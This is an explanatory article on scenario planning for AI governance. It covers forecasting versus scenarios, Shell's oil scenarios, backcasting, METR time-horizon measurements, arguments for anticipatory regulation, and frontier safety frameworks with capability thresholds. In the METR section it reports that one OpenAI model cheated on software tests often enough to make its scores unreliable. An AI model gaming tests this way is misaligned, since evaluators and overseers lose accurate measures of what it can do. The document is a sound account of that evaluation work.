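# Scenario planning for the governance of future AI capabilities

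## What scenario planning is

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners write several coherent and clearly different descriptions of how the world might change, then ask how a plan would fare in each. Military strategists developed the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Governments, companies and research groups now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where they have to write rules for systems that do not exist yet.

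A scenario is a description of a possible future, written to test plans. Its writers need not think it the most likely future. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable an event is, and can later be scored against what happened.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Predicting when AGI will arrive is forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites a recent large survey in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. But the study recommends that policymakers ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures. In scenario planning, a planner might suppose that AGI arrives in 2029, and then check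 which government agencies would have the staff and legal powers to cope. The study compares this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

Many writers combine forecasting with scenario planning. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz forecasts a chance of somewhat under 50 percent that AI will become able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He then argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it collapses when events take longer. This second step is a stress test, which checks whether a plan would still work in each of several scenarios, and it depends little on the exact percentage.

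### Kinds of future and kinds of uncertainty

People who study the future professionally distinguish possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures, and scenario planners work mostly with plausible ones. The four-way distinction appears in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science. A possible future is one that nothing we know rules out, such as every state agreeing to halt AI development by 2030. A plausible future is consistent with present evidence and with itself, whatever its probability. A marked slowdown in AI progress is plausible, because developers could run short of data or computing power. A probable future is one that the evidence makes likely, and people who trust trend lines would call continued rapid progress probable. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, whether or not it is probable, such as very capable systems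 under reliable human control.

They do so because of deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. A casino faces risk but not deep uncertainty, since it knows the odds. AI seems to involve deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a survey question can shift the dates experts predict for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, cites a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and forecasters with strong track records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, but the two groups' estimates did not converge.

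GO-Science holds that collecting more data cannot resolve the kind of uncertainty that scenario planning addresses. This seems too strong for AI, since researchers measure what the systems can do every few months, and each measurement makes some futures less plausible. Even so, the data have not shown which future to expect.

A critical uncertainty is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and is very hard to predict. The speed of AI progress meets both conditions. The size of a country's working-age population in 2030 also matters for labour policy, but statisticians can project it closely, so planners can use the same figure in every scenario.

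### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, brought scenarios into planning. RAND then worked mainly for the US Air Force, which had to prepare for nuclear war with no past nuclear wars to learn from. Kahn wrote step-by-step accounts of how such a war might begin and what might follow, and he called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film-making. He left RAND in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute, where he applied the method to economic and social questions.

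Pierre Wack, a French planner at Royal Dutch/Shell, adapted scenario planning for business in the early 1970s. Oil companies then expected demand to climb steadily and prices to stay low. Wack's team separated what was bound to happen from what was uncertain. Demand was rising fast, while the exporting countries were gaining control over their oil and some already earned more than they could usefully spend. The planners concluded that a sharp price rise was almost inevitable and that the main uncertainty was its timing. They presented scenarios based on this reasoning to Shell's directors in 1972. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies during a war between Israel and its neighbours, and within months the price of crude oil had roughly quadrupled.

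Wack gave his own account in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. He wrote that his first scenarios had only set out uncertainties that managers already knew about, and that the managers did nothing with them. The later scenarios challenged the managers' assumptions. The planners warned the exploration side that Shell would lose most of its concessions, and told the refining and shipping side to expect slow growth. According to Wack, Shell therefore understood the shock sooner than its rivals and adjusted its investments earlier.

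People disagree about how much of Shell's later success this explains. Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the scenario work, including Peter Schwartz, who later headed the team and whose 1991 book made the story popular. Nobody can observe how Shell would have done without scenarios. Others also saw trouble ahead. James Akins, an oil specialist at the US State Department, published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973. Shell's planners had tied the price rise to negotiations due with the producers by 1975, and did not predict the war or the embargo. The scenarios plausibly prepared some managers to recognise the shock, but the record does not establish that they made Shell rich.

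### The main techniques

The simplest technique is the two-axis grid. Planners take two critical uncertainties, pick two extremes for each, and combine them into four scenarios. Finer grids work the same way. Convergence Analysis crosses three possible arrival times for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Planners cross the factors because they interact. For example, an early arrival might be better than a late one if making AI safe turned out to be easy, even though a late arrival may look safer.

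Other planners combine many factors, as in the UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations, from which the researchers extracted four scenarios using expert forecasts and a computer. Because they used the forecasts to decide which combinations belong together, any errors in the forecasts carry over to the scenarios.

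A single narrative follows one course of events in detail, often with dates, so that readers can see how one step would lead to the next. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best-known example about AI. In a game, people play officials or executives and respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds, as in RAND's crisis games about advanced AI. To search for robust policies, analysts test each option against many scenarios and keep the options that do acceptably in most of them, even if they are best in none.

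In backcasting, the planner starts from a desired future and works back to the steps needed to reach it. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named the method in 1982 while asking how a country could reach a low-energy future that no trend was leading to.

Suppose a government wants a rule in force by 2032 that no company may let an AI system run part of the power grid until an independent inspector has tested and approved the system. The planner works backward, asking what must be true just before that. By 2031 the inspector needs the legal power to refuse approval and to withdraw it. By 2030 it needs tests that grid engineers trust, and people who can run them. Trial inspections therefore have to start by about 2028, so developers have to give inspectors access to their systems in 2027. If no law or contract provides for that access, securing it is the first thing to work on.

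Convergence Analysis recommends something close to this under the name "theories of victory", meaning descriptions of how humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe and the path to that outcome. It argues that designing a strategy to reach one outcome is more straightforward than designing one to avoid many. It also says the desired future should be sustainable. Sustainability matters because small annual risks accumulate. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

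Backcasting has two weaknesses. People disagree about which future they want, and the method cannot settle that disagreement. It also tends to produce a single path, which may depend on the cooperation of rivals who don't intend to cooperate. Planners can reduce the second problem by testing the path against scenarios in which the rivals refuse.

### AI capability, accountability and the time horizon

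An AI capability is something an AI system can do, as distinct from how people use the system or what harm it has caused. For example, a system may be able to find security flaws in software before anyone has used it to break into a computer. Scenario planners care about this distinction because a rule that responds only to harm takes effect too late to prevent that harm.

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. A developer is accountable in this sense if it must answer a regulator's questions about its safety tests and faces a fine for poor answers. Publishing the same tests voluntarily makes a developer open, but not accountable unless some body can act on what it finds in them.

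Planners who write scenarios about AI capabilities need a measure of how capable a system is. The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

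METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An 80 percent chance requires a shorter task, a quarter as long if β = 1.

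A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

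The readings have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to February 2026. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) covers two later models, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a November figure from the news site The Information.

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon | Source |
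|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic | at least 16 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | OpenAI | 11.3 to over 270 hours | The Decoder |
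| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI | about one work week | Faisal |

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To place a system on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the system fails, and it was running out of them. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its score depended on how METR counted the cheating, and METR regards none of the values for that model as a reliable measure.

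Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is below the 16-hour limit, but the upper end of its interval is far above it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks. The figure of one work week for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, but is best treated as approximate because it is second-hand, from the press.

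Estimates of the doubling time have shortened too. The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Press reports on the November update give about four months for METR's earlier chart, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the new one. Starting from tasks that take a 40-hour week, a planner would expect tasks of a little over three weeks after a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about ten weeks if it doubles every 3.6 months.

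Critics doubt that such numbers carry over to ordinary work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The low bar affects the measured task length more than its rate of growth, since METR finds a very similar trend at 80 percent success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, does challenge the rate of growth. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in real research work, and that OpenAI's internal figure at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them; when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none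 of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Planners can still use the time horizon as a signpost, which is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that prompts them to revise a plan. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments that had assumed AGI would arrive late should reconsider when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. The November figures put that point only one or two doublings away on METR's tasks. Going by Naam's evidence, it is much further off in real workplaces, so whoever writes the signpost has to state whether it refers to METR's tasks or to real workplaces.

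## Why assess AI capabilities that do not exist yet

Governments have usually regulated a technology after seeing what harm it does. Advocates of assessing AI capabilities earlier argue that rules take years to make, that some harms are permanent, that people can steer a technology most easily before they know its effects, and that companies accept limits more readily before they have a product to sell. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and critics object that assessing imagined systems also does damage.

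### The cost of waiting

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act and will find the law difficult to amend. The technology kept changing after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models that the original text lacked.

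A simple illustration gives a sense of the delay. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's tests, and a rule takes 24 months to make. Six doublings happen in that time:

2^(24/4) = 2^6 = 64

Suppose a rule takes 24 months to make, and the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months. If lawmakers start work when systems can do one-hour tasks, the rule takes effect when systems can do 64-hour tasks, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. With a doubling time of seven months, systems would be able to do tasks of about 11 hours by then. At the four-month rate, cutting the rule-making to 12 months would reduce the figure from 64 hours to 8, so faster procedures would also help a great deal.

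Task length does not measure danger, and the trend may not continue. A law that lists forbidden abilities may be out of date by the time it takes effect, while a law that requires an outside test before each release still makes sense as systems improve. Because lawmaking is slow, drafters have reason to consider future capabilities, but also to write rules that work even if their predictions are wrong.

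Late rules can be good enough when people can repair the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of cars, which people started cleaning up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Control did catch up, but the article counts this pattern as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens before the rules arrive.

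Some AI harms could not be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall the copies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, warns that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm. It acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely this is. It also argues that policymakers should supplement evidence of observed harms with modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

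### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but doesn't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but people have invested in the technology and built their routines around it, and control "has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

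In *The social control of technology* (1980), Collingridge held that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, so he looked for ways out of the dilemma other than better prediction. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted decision-makers to keep their options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and prefer decisions they can correct later. A system of many small units, for example, is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones.

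Following this advice, a hospital that uses AI might keep enough staff who can read scans without the software, or sign a contract that lets it change supplier within a month. Both measures are useful in several futures. The dilemma is therefore a stronger argument for preparing for a range of scenarios than for making a detailed early rule based on one forecast.

History also suggests that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes several kinds of cases where societies managed new risks fairly well. Sometimes the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process gives off a known pollutant. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. According to the article, risks are harder to manage where the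 capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

General-purpose AI fits partly into each group. An AI system that finds security flaws in software does harm in a familiar way, and security teams already know many of the defences. Few companies can train the largest models, which makes inspection easier. But people can use the same model to write code, get medical advice and commit fraud, and they may find uses that its developer never considered.

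Acting early is also risky, because a bad rule can become entrenched just as a bad technology can. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* explains what writers on AI policy call the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while one that acts without a sound technical understanding may design its measures badly.

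### Promises made before there is anything to sell

Suppose a company promises to let outside inspectors examine any AI system that could replace its research staff, and to delay the release until they have finished. Two years before such a system exists, the promise costs little, and nobody in the company knows how much revenue a delay would lose. Once the system is ready, customers are waiting, a rival may release first, and the company can count the money it would give up by keeping its promise.

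Bommasani and colleagues make the related argument that early design choices shape what people can do later, using the founding of the internet as a case study. But neither their report nor Collingridge's argument shows that companies keep early promises better than late ones. Companies may easily abandon a promise that was easy to make, unless someone outside the company can enforce it. This premise has the least evidence of the four, though the reasoning about incentives is plausible.

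In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) argues that a technology calls for this kind of advance work when progress is fast, the gap between a discovery and its wide use is short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them. Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, but he admits that the short gap is contentious, because new technologies often take a long time to spread through an economy. He replies that companies can deliver a new model to billions of people through an ordinary software update. However, an organisation may still need years to change how it works after it receives the model.

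Lazar's main example of success is research on discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers warned that these systems would treat minorities unfairly if organisations used them carelessly, and proposed remedies. Lazar thinks the harm has been smaller than their warnings might have led people to expect. As with Shell's scenarios, it is hard to know how much of this is due to foresight, and a warning looks exaggerated later if people acted on it and prevented the harm. Some of the best-known work in the field also examined existing systems rather than future ones. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, for instance, tested gender-classification software that companies were already selling.

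### What an actor answers for before any harm occurs

Accountability normally concerns what an actor has already done. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) calls the body that judges the actor a forum. One example in the paper is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed 25 elected barons to confront the king of England over his conduct and to use force if he offered no redress. It is less clear how a forum could hold a company accountable for a model that nobody has built.

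One reason to assess AI capabilities before they exist is that people behave differently when they expect to be questioned. Kun quotes Bovens, who wrote that accountability "is also about prevention and anticipation", because actors foresee a bad verdict and adjust their policies. But this only works if they know beforehand what the forum judging them will ask about.

Prospective responsibility is the duty a person has, because of their role, to guard against a type of harm before it happens. A driver must guard against collisions, for example, and a surgeon against injuring the patient. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people who deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Checking every step would remove the benefit of using an agent, so the deployer decides in advance what the agent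 is for, what it may do and when it must stop and ask, then inspects the results and revises the instructions.

According to Baum and colleagues, the deployer fulfils the duty only by doing this properly. If nobody can make a system properly overseeable, the deployer must postpone its use. If harm happens anyway, the deployer must answer for it even if not at fault, because it had an earlier chance to take precautions.

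Their argument concerns agents that somebody is about to use. Extending it to capabilities still years away also requires claiming that the actor's role includes looking ahead. That claim is strong for a company that announces it is trying to build the capability, and for a ministry whose job is to protect the power grid. It is much weaker for a small firm that buys an AI product and cannot know what the next version will do.

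What the actor answers for is its preparation, which a forum can inspect now. A fire inspector who finds a theatre's exits locked doesn't need to wait for a fire. In the same way, a regulator could ask an AI developer:

- which capabilities it expects in its next models, and on what evidence
- which safeguards it will have ready before each capability arrives
- which test result would make it delay or withdraw a model
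- who in the company can take that decision, and who can overrule it

Suppose a developer says in January that a certain test result would stop it from releasing a model, gets that result in June and releases the model anyway. The regulator can then compare what the developer did with what it said it would do. It would be unfair to punish the developer for missing something nobody could have foreseen, but fair to hold it accountable for not looking, concealing what it found or ignoring its own plan.

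Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* poses a similar test for organisations that use AI: if the use of a system grew a hundredfold, who would review the extra decisions, who could stop the system, and who would answer to the people affected? Suppose one official in a benefits office spends ten minutes on each of the 40 refusals an AI system drafts a day. If the system drafted 4,000, the official would have six seconds for each. The official would still be responsible on paper but could no longer examine each case. Something similar has reportedly happened already at the American health insurer Cigna, where doctors using a claims-review system spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

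### Whether future risks crowd out present harms

The most common objection is that talk of future AI draws attention away from the harm that AI does today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that made this complaint and called stories about existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) unconstructive fearmongering. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) develop the objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but mainly criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

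Loi and colleagues object to the way longtermists calculate expected value. Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance of saving ten trillion future people. Its expected value is 100 billion lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive. No measure against discrimination or unsafe working conditions can match that, however urgent it is. They conclude that longtermists and people who work on present harms cannot have a genuine dialogue while longtermists calculate this way.

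This is a good argument against one way of ranking risks, but scenario planners don't need that ranking. A health ministry that prepares for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals in 2029 is trying to protect the people who will be patients then, just as it would with any other emergency plan.

The position paper also describes money and access. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, put $336 million into AI safety research, and its fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show influence, but to show that it displaced other work, we would need to know what the funder would otherwise have paid for or what the Senate would otherwise have done. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the objection into steps in a similar way.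 For example, critics say that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI and so distracted people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and they ask why more investment should reduce efforts to address present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on individuals. They ran three preregistered survey experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 10,800 people through the online survey platform Prolific and balanced the sample for gender and ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

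Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

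The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
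| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If existential stories distracted people, these numbers would be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted for the apparent effects that so many tests produce by chance. After the adjustment, only the increase in Study 1 is clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual standard, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, and did not reappear in the larger third study. The third study's figures are consistent with a true effect on perceived impact between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In all groups of the third study,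 people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or legislation. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a research funder has a fixed budget. The participants also read only a handful of headlines, so the results don't show how years of such coverage affect editors or ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open. Finally, the headlines were about catastrophe, which is only one of the subjects a scenario can cover.

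Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about the two kinds of risk should not be "either-or". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave a society unable to coordinate against a grave threat. If they are right, protecting courts and elections now also helps society prepare for more capable AI.

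Dramatic stories may be a poor way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An agency that wants public backing for advance planning would probably do better with a scenario about local employment than with one about extinction.

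### Whether speculation does the companies' marketing

AI companies gain when people believe that their products will soon be immensely powerful, so a critic who warns about that power accepts part of the sales pitch. Lazar notes that ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology in the 2000s faced the same complaint. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because it threatens profits only in a scenario where profits would no longer matter. The company can also point to its safety research when asked about harms that would cost it money now.

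Lazar replies that conditional claims cannot plausibly add to hype, because saying what would follow if AI agents became reliable does not imply that they will. He is right about the logic, but a newspaper can easily drop the "if", and a company can quote only the alarming half of the sentence. Planners can reduce this risk by including a scenario in which progress stalls and by stating what evidence would count against each scenario.

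They can also use a company's claims against it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that the company is confident it knows how to build AGI. Lazar suggests asking any laboratory that aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, how citizens would keep democratic control over it. If the company has no answer, its own vision of the future is a reason to supervise it more closely. Being asked this is bad publicity for the company, especially if the law requires it to reply.

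### Who chooses the futures

The people who write scenarios influence what everyone else prepares for. Loi and colleagues object that many discussions treat the arrival of AGI as given, so they consider how policy should adapt to it but leave out whether people want it and who should build it. They also find the focus on human survival less neutral than it looks. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so people can discuss survival without the conflict that comes with taking sides on rights and the distribution of power.

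Writers on global politics make a similar complaint. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of foresight in global health, reports sustained criticism that dramatic stories about AI hide political motives. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries rank existential risk first, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. A planning exercise in London or San Francisco might not include such a case.

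Refusing to write scenarios would not remove this power. The companies plan for future systems anyway, and if public bodies don't, the companies' plans will be the only ones. A better response is to give more people a way to take part. *Artificial Canaries* proposes early warning signs of transformative AI, partly to give a wider range of people the information they need to discuss the future.

An experiment on health care gives some evidence that discussing speculative stories helps people think of a wider range of harms from AI. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read a story, people who also discussed it, and a control group. Worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy made up 79 percent of the control group's answers. Some harms, including cultural and political ones, came up only among those who discussed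 a story.

The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each category. A higher value means more varied answers. Entropy was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with the story alone and 3.70 with discussion, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 of the 17 categories. Entropy does not measure whether the added harms are likely or serious. But if the aim is to keep a few experts from deciding which futures are considered, discussion seems to help more than giving people a finished story.

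### Claims that nobody can check yet

A claim about 2032 cannot be proved wrong until then, when its author may have moved on. Lazar concedes that few futurists hold themselves to their old predictions, and he gives several examples of failed or exaggerated forecasts, including the idea that AI-generated content alone would destroy democratic institutions. Loi and colleagues are especially critical of numerical forecasts. They point out that a coin's probability of landing heads comes from repeated throws, while a probability for human-level AI by 2030 comes from experts' personal judgment. Putting both into the same formula makes the second seem more precise than it is.

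Lazar's answer is to limit how far ahead people look. He defines a technological horizon as the range of possible worlds we can understand reasonably well from what we now know about AI and the society that will use it. He argues that planners should stay within it by considering plausible extensions of present systems and holding present institutions roughly fixed. They should ask which features of a system would make a particular harm or benefit more likely, rather than predict how everything will turn out.

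Lazar uses the example of AI agents. They might stall for years because they are too unreliable, learn to do nearly anything a competent person can do on a computer, or surpass people altogether. Lazar does not need to choose between these, because he asks what each would mean in an economy where a few large platform companies already have great power over their users. He concludes that capable agents would tend to concentrate that power further. Other forces could outweigh this tendency.

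Researchers can check parts of a claim about future AI before that future arrives. For example, they can study whether shopping agents already steer users toward the platform's own products, and measure whether agents are becoming more reliable. They cannot check in advance how a whole economy would respond. Assuming that institutions stay the same can also lead planners to overlook reforms or political upheavals that would change the result.

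Lazar admits that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, but he places transformative AI within the horizon. By transformative AI he means AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has unprecedented abilities. He expects it to resemble present systems in design and to arrive in a world broadly like ours. He supports the claim about design by comparing DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which had a similar architecture. But the comparison also counts against him, because a person who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 could not have worked out from its design what R1 would be able to do or how people would use it.

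AlgorithmWatch and Lazar disagree less about nearer systems. Loi and colleagues want strong safeguards for an uncertain future and are willing to borrow forecasting methods, provided that rights and democratic choice are still considered. A plan for AI agents that make purchases on existing platforms could satisfy both AlgorithmWatch and Lazar. A plan for a society with superintelligent AI would satisfy Lazar only if those systems and that society turn out to be similar enough to today's for the plan to apply. AlgorithmWatch would first ask why anyone had assumed that such a society was coming.

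## Safety frameworks and laws that set thresholds in advance

AI developers and some governments have begun to write rules for AI capabilities that no system has yet. Most of these rules are if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place. The level of capability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. The developer has to decide in advance what to do when a model reaches the threshold, but does not have to predict when that will happen.

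### From a route to harm to a promise

The people who draft such a commitment start with a small scenario of how harm could happen. For example, a criminal group without expert hackers might use an AI model to find an unknown flaw in the software hospitals rely on, then shut the hospitals down and demand a ransom.

Next, the drafters ask which AI capability would open that route. Criminals can already buy simple hacking tools, so a model that writes more of them changes little. The drafters therefore set the threshold at a model that could break into well-defended systems without expert help, because that would change a great deal.

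They then choose a test. Testers might give the model programs with recently discovered flaws and count how many it can exploit, having decided in advance which score counts as a warning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model.

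Finally, the drafters state which safeguards the developer must apply if a model meets the test. These might include stronger protection against theft of the model, monitoring users, and limiting access to vetted security staff. The drafters should also state how well the safeguards must work and what happens if they fall short, usually a pause.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal commitment as a pair of thresholds. In symbols:

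if R ≥ r\*, then C ≥ c\*, or else pause

Here R is an indicator of risk, such as the test score, and C measures how well the safeguards work. The developer should choose r\* and c\* so that the remaining risk stays below a level it has stated in advance, with a margin for error.

Suppose a developer will accept at most one successful attack in ten years. It expects 100 serious attempts a year and thinks 2 percent of them would succeed with the model's unrestricted help. That makes 20 successes in ten years, so the safeguards have to stop 95 percent of them. If there are 1,000 attempts a year instead, the safeguards have to stop 99.5 percent. Nobody knows these numbers well for AI, but other people can challenge a developer's guesses if it writes them down.

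### From Seoul to the company frameworks

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, proposed commitments of this kind in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published one that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which it called its estimates of the thresholds speculative.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according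 to Stelling and colleagues.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers three areas and sets two thresholds in each. A model that reaches "High" makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

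| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
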